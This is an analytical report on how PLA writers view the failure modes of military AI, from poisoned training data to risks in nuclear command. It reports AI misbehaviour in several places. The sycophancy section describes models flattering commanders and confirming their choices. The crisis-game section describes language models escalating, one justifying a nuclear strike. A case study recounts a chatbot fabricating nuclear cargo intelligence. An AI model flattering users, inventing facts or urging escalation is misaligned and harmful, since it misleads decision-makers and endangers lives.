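Unlike bad weather, an enemy will actively look for ways to confuse the software. The simplest trick is a decoy, such as an inflatable launcher with a heater inside to imitate a warm engine. A subtler trick is to alter a real object slightly, for example with a painted pattern, so that the software misidentifies it but a person would not. Engineers call this kind of input an adversarial sample.

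In data poisoning, the enemy tampers with the training data instead. Suppose someone adds a few hundred images of launchers that have a certain roof marking and are labeled "bus". The software may then ignore every launcher with that marking. Ordinary tests would not reveal the fault, because the test images would not include the marking.

Chinese authors worry about all of these. Some in CSET's sample feared that false targets and camouflage would fool China's own sensors, and others that an enemy would contaminate training data. They added that a larger store of data is harder to protect, which is a problem for an army trying to collect more. One article cited a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at a Nevada air base as evidence that even the most advanced armed forces are vulnerable.

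In the later articles that Wang and colleagues read, PLA writers expected enemies to use fake signals, maps and videos against Chinese AI, so they thought AI would "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. Others feared hidden backdoors in the software, or attacks on the computing centres and power plants that AI depends on. Researchers at a PLA army institute have published a method for rating how vulnerable different AI systems are.

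Chinese officers have to consider adversaries who would try to make their AI fail. Chang Chih-wei's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in the Taiwanese navy's journal, recommends that the navy develop ways to pollute the PLA's data and lure its forces with tactical deception, to defeat the AI that the PLA uses to predict Taiwanese moves.

### Five steps at 95 per cent

Small failure rates add up when the output of one system becomes the input of the next. Take an attack on a mobile launcher in five steps: a satellite detects an object, software identifies it as a launcher, a drone tracks it, command software assigns a missile, and the missile hits. Assume that each step works 95 per cent of the time and that the steps are independent, which means that success or failure at one says nothing about the others. The chance that all five work is then

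0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The attack fails nearly one time in four, although no single step fails more than one time in twenty. Some failures are harmless misses, but in others the missile may hit a bus. For the whole chain to work 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99 per cent of the time.

In practice the steps are seldom independent, because one cause can upset several at once. Jamming, for example, can corrupt the satellite's data, cut the drone's link and misdirect the missile. Suppose the enemy jams on one day in ten, and each step works 99 per cent of the time on clear days but only 59 per cent on jammed days. Each step still averages 95 per cent, so a summary of test results would look the same as before. But the whole chain now works about 95 per cent of the time on clear days and about 7 per cent on jammed days. Its average over all days is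 86 per cent, which is higher than the 77 per cent for independent steps. A commander should not rely much on that average, because the enemy decides when to jam.

Shared causes of failure also make backups less useful. If two programs each misidentify 5 vehicles in 100 and their errors are independent, both will misidentify the same vehicle only once in 400 cases. But if engineers trained both programs on the same images, one good decoy may fool them both.

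### Testing

Testing is the usual way to find such faults before a war. Writers in CSET's sample generally agreed that it was essential and were openly unhappy with how China tests military AI. Tests are costly, can cause accidents, and can't cover every situation an autonomous weapon may face. The PLA also lacked agreed standards for what to test, and engineers were developing uncrewed boats and submarines without robust technical standards to make them work together. One source described the development of combat systems as "scattered and chaotic".

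Some proposals were practical, such as building a standard dataset for comparing AI-guided missiles and special test sites for uncrewed equipment. Several authors wanted every supplier to test its own product before anyone joined the parts together, and someone to test the combined system afterward. A drone that flies well alone, for example, still needs testing in a swarm. Testing the whole system would also show a buyer whether jamming causes several parts to fail at once.

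Bresnick saw similar difficulties with trustworthiness and data in the US armed forces, but he listed standards, testing and sensors among the problems that may matter especially for the PLA. The newest articles in his sample are from 2022, and the PLA may have improved since. In July 2026, Xi asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions, but he did not say how much already takes place.

### Answers without reasons

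A commander can ask a staff officer why he recommends a strike, but can't question a neural network in the same way, because this software learns by adjusting internal numbers that don't translate into reasons. This makes it hard for the commander to judge the network's recommendation, and for engineers to find what to repair after a mistake. CSET lists more complaints about this opacity than about any other defect of AI, though these are examples, not a count of articles. One author called it one of the main bottlenecks in the technology's development.

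The complaint also comes from high up in the PLA. According to Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, researchers in the CMC's Joint Staff wrote in a journal article that opaque algorithms had caused a "trust crisis". They also asked whether the operator, the developer or the state should answer for civilian deaths or war crimes when AI is involved. That will be hard to settle if an army can't reconstruct why its software chose a target.

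On the last day of 2024, *PLA Daily* argued that machines should analyse data and suggest actions, while commanders make the final decisions as a safeguard against errors that nobody can trace inside the software. *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a January 2025 South China Morning Post report in The Star, describes this arrangement as "humans plan and AI executes". *PLA Daily* also argued that AI cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them.

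The slogan doesn't specify how detailed the human plan must be. It would even fit a drone with the human out of the loop, as long as an officer had planned where it should search and what it should attack. The sentence about final decisions suggests that the newspaper wanted more human involvement than this, but it is unclear whether the commander must approve each attack.

Language models can also produce false statements that look right, which engineers call hallucinations. A model writes its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, and nothing in that process checks the answer against a record. If a user asks for the range of a missile that the model's training text never covered, the model may give a plausible but wrong figure.

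In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, some *PLA Daily* writers argued that it could give only random answers on military subjects outside its training data and that nobody could update it in real time, as Takagi reports. Plausible wrong answers are a worse problem than random ones because they are harder to spot. The complaint about updating is now dated, since a model can draw on new documents, as in the Norinco patent with its separate store of current intelligence, though it can still misread them. In the articles that Wang and colleagues collected, PLA researchers were still looking for ways to reduce hallucinations.

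### Flattery and misplaced trust

Language models sometimes repeat a user's mistakes because they tend to agree with the user, a fault known as sycophancy. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model becomes more likely to agree. If a commander asks for signs that an enemy fleet will turn north, a sycophantic model will list them and may leave out the signs that it will turn south.

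On 9 June 2026, *PLA Daily* called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to an army that increasingly relies on automated systems, according to Liu in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The newspaper's writer feared that models would keep users in "information cocoons", where they see mostly what they already believe, and would confirm choices commanders had made in advance. This could lead to miscalculation, heavier losses and harm to civilians.

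Sputnik's Arabic service, summarising the South China Morning Post's coverage, lists some of the proposed remedies. In sensitive tasks, the software should display its main assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion, alternative scenarios and the level of risk. People should then review the answer and compare it with other models' answers. Comparing answers would help as long as the models don't share the same bias, but so many of the PLA's known language-model projects use DeepSeek that some of these comparisons could be between closely related models.

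Western researchers also worry about sycophantic AI. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), a paper in *Global Policy*, examines the problem in military decision-support systems generally. But the PLA may have less protection against it than some other armies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that subordinates in China's system filter intelligence to suit the leadership. If so, PLA commanders need software that will disagree with them.

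Automation bias makes all of these errors harder to catch. An officer who has seen the software identify fifty vehicles correctly has little reason to study the fifty-first, and in combat he may have only a few seconds. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese scholars also worry that AI will make mistakes no person would make, and that users will overlook them because they are hard to imagine. The American armed forces face similar risks, and Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's language-model tools could weaken human judgement.

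Some Chinese soldiers have the opposite problem and trust their equipment too little. On 18 May 2026 *PLA Daily* complained that troops in some units did not trust their new equipment or could not operate it properly, while other units treated it as treasure and kept it in storage, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. *PLA Daily* did not name the units or say how many there were. If the complaint is accurate, the PLA has to teach some soldiers to trust intelligent machines while warning others not to trust them too much.

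The newspaper's standard reassurance is that a human commander has the final say. Lim counted 45 articles that said so explicitly in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Much of the rise came from the newspaper writing more about AI. The share of articles mentioning AI that included this reassurance grew from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent.

Giving a commander the final say is useful only if he is able to disagree with the machine. The PLA has long criticised its own officers for "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation independently, make operational decisions or handle the unexpected. Officers need those skills to notice when the software is wrong. PLA authors have proposed standard AI courses, a library of practice cases, and postings to civilian construction projects where officers would work alongside AI. Teaching officers how the software fails is probably the most useful part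 of such training, but the proposals aren't evidence that many officers have received it.

### Losing control

Humans can lose control of a weapon through ordinary technical failures. A drone that has lost its radio link may carry on with an order that no longer makes sense, such as attacking a harbour after a ceasefire. A fault in its code may make it go after the wrong kind of target. In a swarm, each drone reacts to its neighbours, so an error can spread until the whole group does something its designers never tested.

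Writers in *PLA Daily* have warned that uncrewed weapons might act against their operators' intentions and, if out of control, might kill innocent people indiscriminately. Takagi reports that one writer wanted engineers to prevent flaws in design and manufacture, and opposed removing human control completely. Others in the newspaper looked forward to swarms that, like flocks of birds, have a collective intelligence that no single drone has. Some writers see this unplanned group behaviour as a danger.

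Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little in PLA publications about "uncontrolled AI agency" or the risk that AI would escalate a conflict. This seems to contradict Takagi and CSET, who found that Chinese writers often feared AI would make wars more likely and harder to contain. The findings may differ partly because the researchers chose their articles differently. Bresnick searched for "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would tend to turn up articles about escalation. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on technical journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, whose contributors are more likely to write about guidance and target detection.

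The researchers may also have meant different things by loss of control. A drone that strays after a software fault is a familiar engineering problem, and PLA writers do discuss it. "Uncontrolled AI agency" suggests something closer to an AI system that pursues its own aims, which is a more speculative danger. Wang and colleagues could not tell why the subject was missing. PLA researchers may not take it seriously, may discuss it only in classified journals, or may leave it to civilian experts.

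### Worried and hopeful at once

This literature is not a random sample of what officers think, because censors and cautious authors remove some worries before publication. Chinese officials also raise some worries to criticise foreigners. On 11 March 2026, for instance, Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, answered a question about American military operations against Venezuela and Iran by warning against giving algorithms power over life and death. A PLA social media account likewise said the United States risked opening "Pandora's box" after Google loosened its limits on military AI. Such statements are poor evidence of what worries the PLA about its own weapons.

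People who admit a weakness may also be asking for money to fix it. The vice-chairman who thought Chinese sensors were inferior also called for an industrial policy that would fund companies developing better ones. He may well have been right about the sensors, but his alliance's members would have benefited from the policy whether or not he was. A laboratory that calls data shortages a grave problem and works on algorithms that need less data has a similar interest.

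The warnings also do not show what units do in practice. Haver judged that the PLA had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, despite years of articles about the limits of language models. The buyers may have read those articles and added checks, or they may never have seen them. The publications do show that people inside the PLA have access to knowledge of these failures, including those caused by skewed data or by models that flatter their users.

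Many of the Chinese experts who worry about military AI still want it. Those in CSET's sample called AI a "double-edged sword", but appeared to favour developing it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then at the CMC, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Other Chinese theorists went much further. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* quotes one who expected the fantasies of "mythological fiction" to come true. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, still described a plan to open a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

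In the *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi read, writers optimistic about AI cited its high scores in American law and biology exams as a sign that it could surpass most commanders. This argument is weak because exams have answer keys and, unlike war, involve no opponent trying to deceive the candidate.

The newspaper also used the example of London in the early 20th century, where the manure from 300,000 horses seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced them. It suggested that AI might similarly eliminate many problems of conventional warfare. AI may eliminate some, such as the need to send a person into a minefield, but the shortage of combat data is a problem that AI itself creates for an army.

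## How could an AI error turn into a clash between China and another power?

An AI error can become an international crisis if someone acts on it against another state and that state believes the act was deliberate. Many errors stay inside one army, as when a drone misidentifies a truck in an exercise. A crisis of this kind would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows though neither side meant it to. It could begin with false intelligence, a decision made too fast for review, cyber defences that react to one another, or an accident with an uncrewed craft. If CNN's sources are right, an American error produced false intelligence that nearly led to a clash in the spring of 2026.

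### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN an intelligence report that had circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) and The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retell CNN's account in detail:

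1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it.
2. The chatbot's answer drew on public information and secret intercepted signals, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out.
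4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed troops got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's part in it and found the mistake.

The two retellings differ on whether the analyst gave the chatbot the intercepts or the chatbot already had access to them in government files. If it already had access, it was presumably an official tool, but CNN could not establish whether it was official or commercial.

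The formatting probably did as much harm as the wrong answer, because a claim in a standard report looks as though trained people have checked it. An officer who sees the same claim from a chatbot knows to be careful with it. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

A human could have stopped the error at several points. The analyst, or a second analyst before the report went out, could have compared the answer with the manifest. A label saying that AI had identified the cargo would have given commanders a reason to ask questions. Officials caught the error at the last chance, before the boarding. If a routine review made them look again, the safeguards worked, though late, but if they looked again because somebody had a hunch, the next false report may get through.

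The story rests on unnamed sources. Four told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed troops were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, and the ship's name is not public. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to CNN. A US defence official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification", which neither confirms nor denies the story.

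One source said the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives a milder prediction, that a boarding would have caused a "significant diplomatic incident", and an older case supports this. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The dispute lasted weeks, until inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. Beijing was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The 2026 plan was more dangerous because armed troops would have boarded in the middle of a war, when one frightened sailor or soldier might have started a fight.

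The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language *Global Times* (环球时报), reports that some Chinese internet users made a similar point in September 2026. They accused the US military of blaming AI for old weaknesses in its intelligence, and recalled the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. They have a point, but AI probably makes such mistakes more frequent. *AI誤判中國船載核武計畫零件！美軍一度要攔截*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that some older intelligence officials think the technology pressures analysts to publish faster. Younger analysts are also more likely to trust it uncritically. CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

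The Chinese reaction in the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, was fairly mild. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who called cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement for managing crises and said neither country would have to share its algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. Neither *Global Times* article quotes a Chinese official, so they are weak evidence of what the government concluded.

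A Chinese analyst could make the same mistake about an American ship, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about a near miss in Beijing.

### Decisions too fast for review

The crew of a warship under missile attack might have less than two minutes to respond. A missile flying just above the waves may not appear on radar until it is about 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second it arrives in 100 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 33. In that time the crew must identify it, decide what to do and launch an interceptor early enough to meet it, so navies have defensive systems that can fire automatically.

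During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Because the airmen were British and American, the two allied governments investigated and did not retaliate. If a battery on Taiwan or an American destroyer mistakenly shot down a Chinese aircraft in the same way, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether it was under attack.

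Some Chinese officers have expected the problem to get worse. According to Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College foresaw a "singularity" on the battlefield, after which people could no longer keep up with the speed of machine decisions. An army that expects this has a reason to automate early, which also leaves its rival less time to respond.

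Once a missile is in view, a human veto is of little use because the operator knows only what the screen shows. It is better to intervene earlier, when a commander decides whether to switch on the automatic mode, where it may fire, and at what kinds of target. After a mistaken shot, leaders on the other side can order their forces to hold fire until they know what happened, unless they have already given local commanders or machines permission to shoot back.

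### Cyber defences that answer each other

Most automated cyber defence is harmless to other countries, because it only blocks traffic and isolates infected machines inside its owner's network. It becomes dangerous when the software also tries to disable the computer the attack seems to come from. If that computer belongs to another state's armed forces, their software may treat this as a new attack and respond.

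Whether the exchange grows depends on how strong each response is compared with the one before. If each side answers with 0.8 times the force it has just received, the tenth response has about a tenth of the original force, and the exchange dies out. If each side answers with 1.5 times the force, the tenth response is about 58 times as strong as the original, and at two seconds per response, reaching it takes 20 seconds. Real cyberattacks do not have a single measurable strength, but the example shows how responses that are each modestly stronger than the last can escalate sharply before anyone reads the first alert.

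In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* magazine that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could automatically strike back at cyberattackers. He objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries, so someone in China could make an attack look Russian. The claim rests on his account alone and concerns an old program. The Chinese procurement notices include software that traces intruders to their source, but they don't show that it retaliates automatically. There is no publicly known case of two states' automated defences escalating against each other.

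Financial markets offer a closer parallel to such a clash than past wars do. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent, and most of the loss reversed within the hour. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Paul Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), used this crash to explain how a "flash war" might start. Two hostile states have no shared authority that can pause both sides.

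Each side can still add a delay on its own, most naturally by letting software defend its networks but requiring a person to approve any action outside them. This sacrifices little protection, because blocking an intruder is usually more urgent than retaliating. Governments have hacked one another for decades, and this has rarely led to military force, perhaps because people had days or weeks to decide on a response.

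### An accident that looks deliberate

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days while each government blamed the other. Both sides knew that people were flying the aircraft. If an uncrewed boat rams a Chinese coastguard ship, the Chinese captain can't tell whether an operator steered it, its software failed or somebody jammed its signals. The best evidence would be in the boat's data logs, which its owner would be reluctant to hand over.

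The country operating the AI system could explain that the incident was an accident, but the other side might not believe it. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course, but the United States called it a spy balloon, postponed the secretary of state's visit to Beijing and shot the balloon down. China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart.

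Chinese officials have their own reason to doubt claims that a strike was an accident. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and said that its intelligence officers had got the location of another building wrong. Many people in China have never accepted this explanation, and they would probably find one that blamed software even less convincing.

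The operator has the first chance to prevent such an accident, by keeping the craft away from foreign ships and setting it to stop or return home if it loses its link. While the link works, a supervisor may be able to take over. After a collision, it is up to the other ship's captain to hold fire and report the collision, and up to the two governments to talk, which a hotline can help them do only if someone answers it.

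### Language models in crisis games

AI could also make a crisis worse by giving aggressive advice. Researchers test for this by having language models play national leaders in a simulated crisis. In the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model play eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The games opened with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Five models each played every opening ten times, for a total of 150 games.

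All five models tended to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It justified one nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest.

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI models play the same crisis. People and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably. When the researchers told the models to simulate players with extreme characters, making those players pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.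 This would be a serious defect in software that an army used to imitate a particular enemy commander.

Most tests that include Chinese models work like questionnaires. For the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote 400 scenarios and put them to seven models. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. So did two American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model in the test, so the results don't divide neatly by country. The models often recommended more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. *Hawkish AI?* (2025), a follow-up from the same centre, found that DeepSeek also leaned towards escalation, especially in scenarios about Western countries. A questionnaire has no opponent who responds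 to the model's choices, so it can't show how a model behaves as a crisis develops.

Newer models still escalate in war games. In a King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another in 21 games. The models almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons (Euronews, 2026), and at least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 20 of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in. Payne did not include a Chinese model, and 21 games that all began as nuclear crises are weak evidence of how models would handle a fishing dispute.

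These rates are poor forecasts of what would happen in a real command post. In the games the model makes the decision, whereas a staff officer would more likely ask it to summarise reports or draft options for a human commander. The results also depend on which actions the researcher lets the model choose, since a model offered a nuclear strike will sometimes select it. The models' training text includes plenty of war fiction, and their choices in the games have no real casualties. The PLA would probably use versions of DeepSeek or Qwen that its own engineers had retrained, and outsiders have not tested those.

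The games are more useful for comparing models. If two models give a commander different advice on the same crisis, he should know this before he relies on either. But most of these experiments test what models recommend when given true information. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot supplied false information, and people then made the aggressive plan themselves. A model that showed restraint in every game could still have misidentified the cargo.

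### What Chinese scholars expect

Chinese civilian scholars and former diplomats discuss escalation openly. In 2020, Fu Ying of Tsinghua University, a former vice foreign minister, and the retired American general John Allen wrote an article urging China and the United States to work together to reduce the risks from AI, including AI-enabled weapons. In 2026, Shen told Feng that AI appeals to the US military because it shortens analysis and speeds up decisions, and that this is dangerous when speed comes before verification. Shen was discussing an American mistake, but his argument applies equally to the PLA's "battle brain".

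Some writers in Chinese defence journals share these worries, but RAND found little about escalation in PLA publications. One reason may be an older belief that skilled commanders can manage escalation. In *War Control* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Burgess Laird found that Chinese military writers tended to hold this belief and paid much less attention to accidental escalation. Laird's sources predate most Chinese writing on military AI, and PLA thinking may have changed. But officers who believe they can control escalation may see faster software mainly as a way to do it better.

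### How AI might calm a crisis

People also misread crises without AI. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Software that flagged the contradiction might have saved the passengers. Similarly, a program that compared the Chinese ship's manifest with independent records might have caught the chatbot's mistake before anyone prepared to board.

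The loss of a machine is also easier to accept than the loss of a crew. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

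Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), using war games with national security professionals. Players responded with more restraint when they lost a drone than when they lost a crewed aircraft. But they were more willing to send drones on risky missions.

Drones could make each encounter safer but the overall situation more dangerous if they lead to many more flights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten crewed flights a year near a disputed island each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious incident. That makes an average of 0.5 incidents a year. If drones cut the chance to 1 per cent per flight but the number of flights rises to 100, the average doubles to one a year.

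## What does AI change about China's nuclear forces?

A clash over a ship or a drone would become far more dangerous if China began to fear for its nuclear weapons. An opponent's AI might threaten China's ability to retaliate by finding its missile launchers and submarines or disrupting the orders sent to them. That threat gives China a reason to use AI to speed up its own warning and planning, even though this would bring new errors into decisions that leaders may have only minutes to make.

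### A promise to strike second

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Saalman (2026) notes that China repeated the promise in two white papers in 2025. China also said that it keeps its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security".

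A country that keeps this promise needs weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike, known as a second-strike capability. Without one, it could not retaliate, so its weapons would deter nobody. China traditionally protected its small force by hiding missiles in tunnels, moving them on mobile launchers, and storing most warheads separately.

SIPRI (2026) estimated that China had 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and counted only 34 as deployed. The United States has about 3,700 warheads. The Pentagon's December 2025 report put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Breaking Defense (2025). To reach 1,000 by then from SIPRI's figure, China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 warheads a year, compared with 20 in the past year.

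A change in timing may matter more than the numbers. The Pentagon judged that in 2024 China "probably made progress" towards an "early warning counterstrike", usually called launch on warning. This means firing back after sensors detect incoming missiles but before the first one explodes, as California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* explains. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the same report, China can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and raise an alert within three to four minutes. The Pentagon also thought China had probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles for this purpose. According to the Heritage Foundation's account of the report, the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024.

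These are American assessments. The exercise shows that crews can launch quickly, but it doesn't show that China's leaders have decided to launch on warning. The wording of China's November 2025 white paper is poor evidence of a recent change. It lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China wants, but the 2015 defence white paper contained much the same list.

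Launching on warning of an attack is arguably compatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China would start a nuclear war while believing it had kept that promise.

### Could AI find the missiles?

A mobile launcher is hard to destroy mainly because it moves. A photograph taken in the morning is of little use if the launcher has driven into a tunnel by noon, and analysts can't search every new image of western China in time. Software like that used to follow ships by satellite could search the images and keep track of a suspicious vehicle.

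Chinese analysts worry that the United States will combine this kind of tracking with precise long-range conventional and nuclear weapons. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a review of Chinese writing on the subject, Yuan (2026) reports that these analysts also expect AI to improve American missile defences. A defence that could not stop a full Chinese salvo might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike.

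In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that AI can cause trouble just by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation is still possible. This makes the fear hard to dispel, because China can't inspect American software to find out how many Chinese launchers it would find.

China is weaker than the United States at sea. It has six submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles, and the United States has 14, according to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*. An expert at Beijing's University of International Relations also considered the Chinese submarines inferior to those of other nuclear powers. Cheap underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages that Chinese submarines must use to reach the open ocean, then follow any that came through. China could do the same to American submarines, and the PLA has asked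 for software that would help detect them.

Other Chinese experts think the threat is exaggerated. In 2021 *PLA Daily* warned that drone swarms might get through air defences and destroy enough of a country's nuclear forces to give the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". But a 2020 article in a Chinese international-relations journal had pointed out that drones with ordinary explosives can't break a reinforced silo and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. It also questioned whether anyone could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the ocean. These are good objections to using drones as weapons, but they are weaker against using drones to find launchers, which ballistic missiles can then destroy.

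An enemy could also attack the networks that control the missiles. AI could allow malicious software to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology feared that such an attack could "paralyze" nuclear systems so fast that the victim would not know who was responsible. They thought this would add to the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, especially for a country that launches on warning. Chinese authors cite American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme as an example of what China might face.

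Some of the danger comes from China's own choices. Its DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would have good reason to hunt conventional DF-26s that threatened their ships, but software that recognises the launcher can't detect which kind of warhead the missile carries. Yuan describes the same problem, which specialists call entanglement, for bases and command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The United States might bomb a command post to stop conventional attacks, and Beijing might take this as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

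### From vulnerable launchers to faster warning

China can respond to these threats by building more missiles, moving them more often, hardening silos and deploying decoys, which all make it more likely that some missiles will survive. Scholars at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies expect China to make its missiles more mobile and better at getting past defences. Chen and Zhu suggested deceiving or attacking the enemy's sensors. China could also launch before the enemy's missiles land, and this option gives it the strongest reason to put AI into its warning system.

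A missile takes about half an hour to reach China from the continental United States, but may take less than 15 minutes from a submarine in the western Pacific. If the alert takes four minutes, and the launch order takes several more to send and carry out, China's leaders might have only a few minutes to think. Chinese experts cited by China Brief fear that the amount of incoming data would overwhelm the leaders, and hope that AI could screen it and give them more time.

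The same process can contribute to an arms race. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that AI would speed up human decisions but that people would stay in the loop. Despite this assurance, Chinese analysts who read about American AI in nuclear command see a greater threat to their own missiles. Chen and Zhu feared that competition could force countries to deploy unsafe AI, and that leaders would have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

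The strength of this pressure depends on whether China's missiles can survive a first strike. Yuan found that Chinese experts are generally confident that deterrence will hold, because nuclear powers harden, hide and duplicate their forces. If they are right, China's leaders can wait for proof that an attack is real. A force that can survive a first strike therefore also protects against mistakes by AI, since a false alarm does little harm to a government that doesn't have to act on it.

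### Where AI would enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold a launch. China publishes little about its system. An American study that Saalman cites concluded that a launch order would most likely go from the Central Military Commission (CMC) to the missile units, bypassing the regional commands that run conventional campaigns.

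Chinese articles on AI in NC3 need careful reading, because many describe American systems or borrow from Western studies. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) translated one passage that lists three ways states could combine AI with nuclear weapons: using AI to analyse intelligence and advise commanders, using it to improve command systems, and building launchers with more autonomy. The passage describes what any state could do, so it is weak evidence of what the writer wants for China.

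Many of the Chinese hopes for AI concern identifying what early-warning satellites detect. If an infrared satellite picks up a sudden bright spot over Montana, where the United States keeps some of its missiles, warning software has to decide whether the spot is a missile's exhaust, a fire or sunlight on a cloud. In 2022 a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued that more reliable detection would make misjudgement less likely. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train the software on missile tests, space launches and simulations. One Chinese observer quoted by China Brief thought that shortages of good data would make AI particularly unreliable in the nuclear field.

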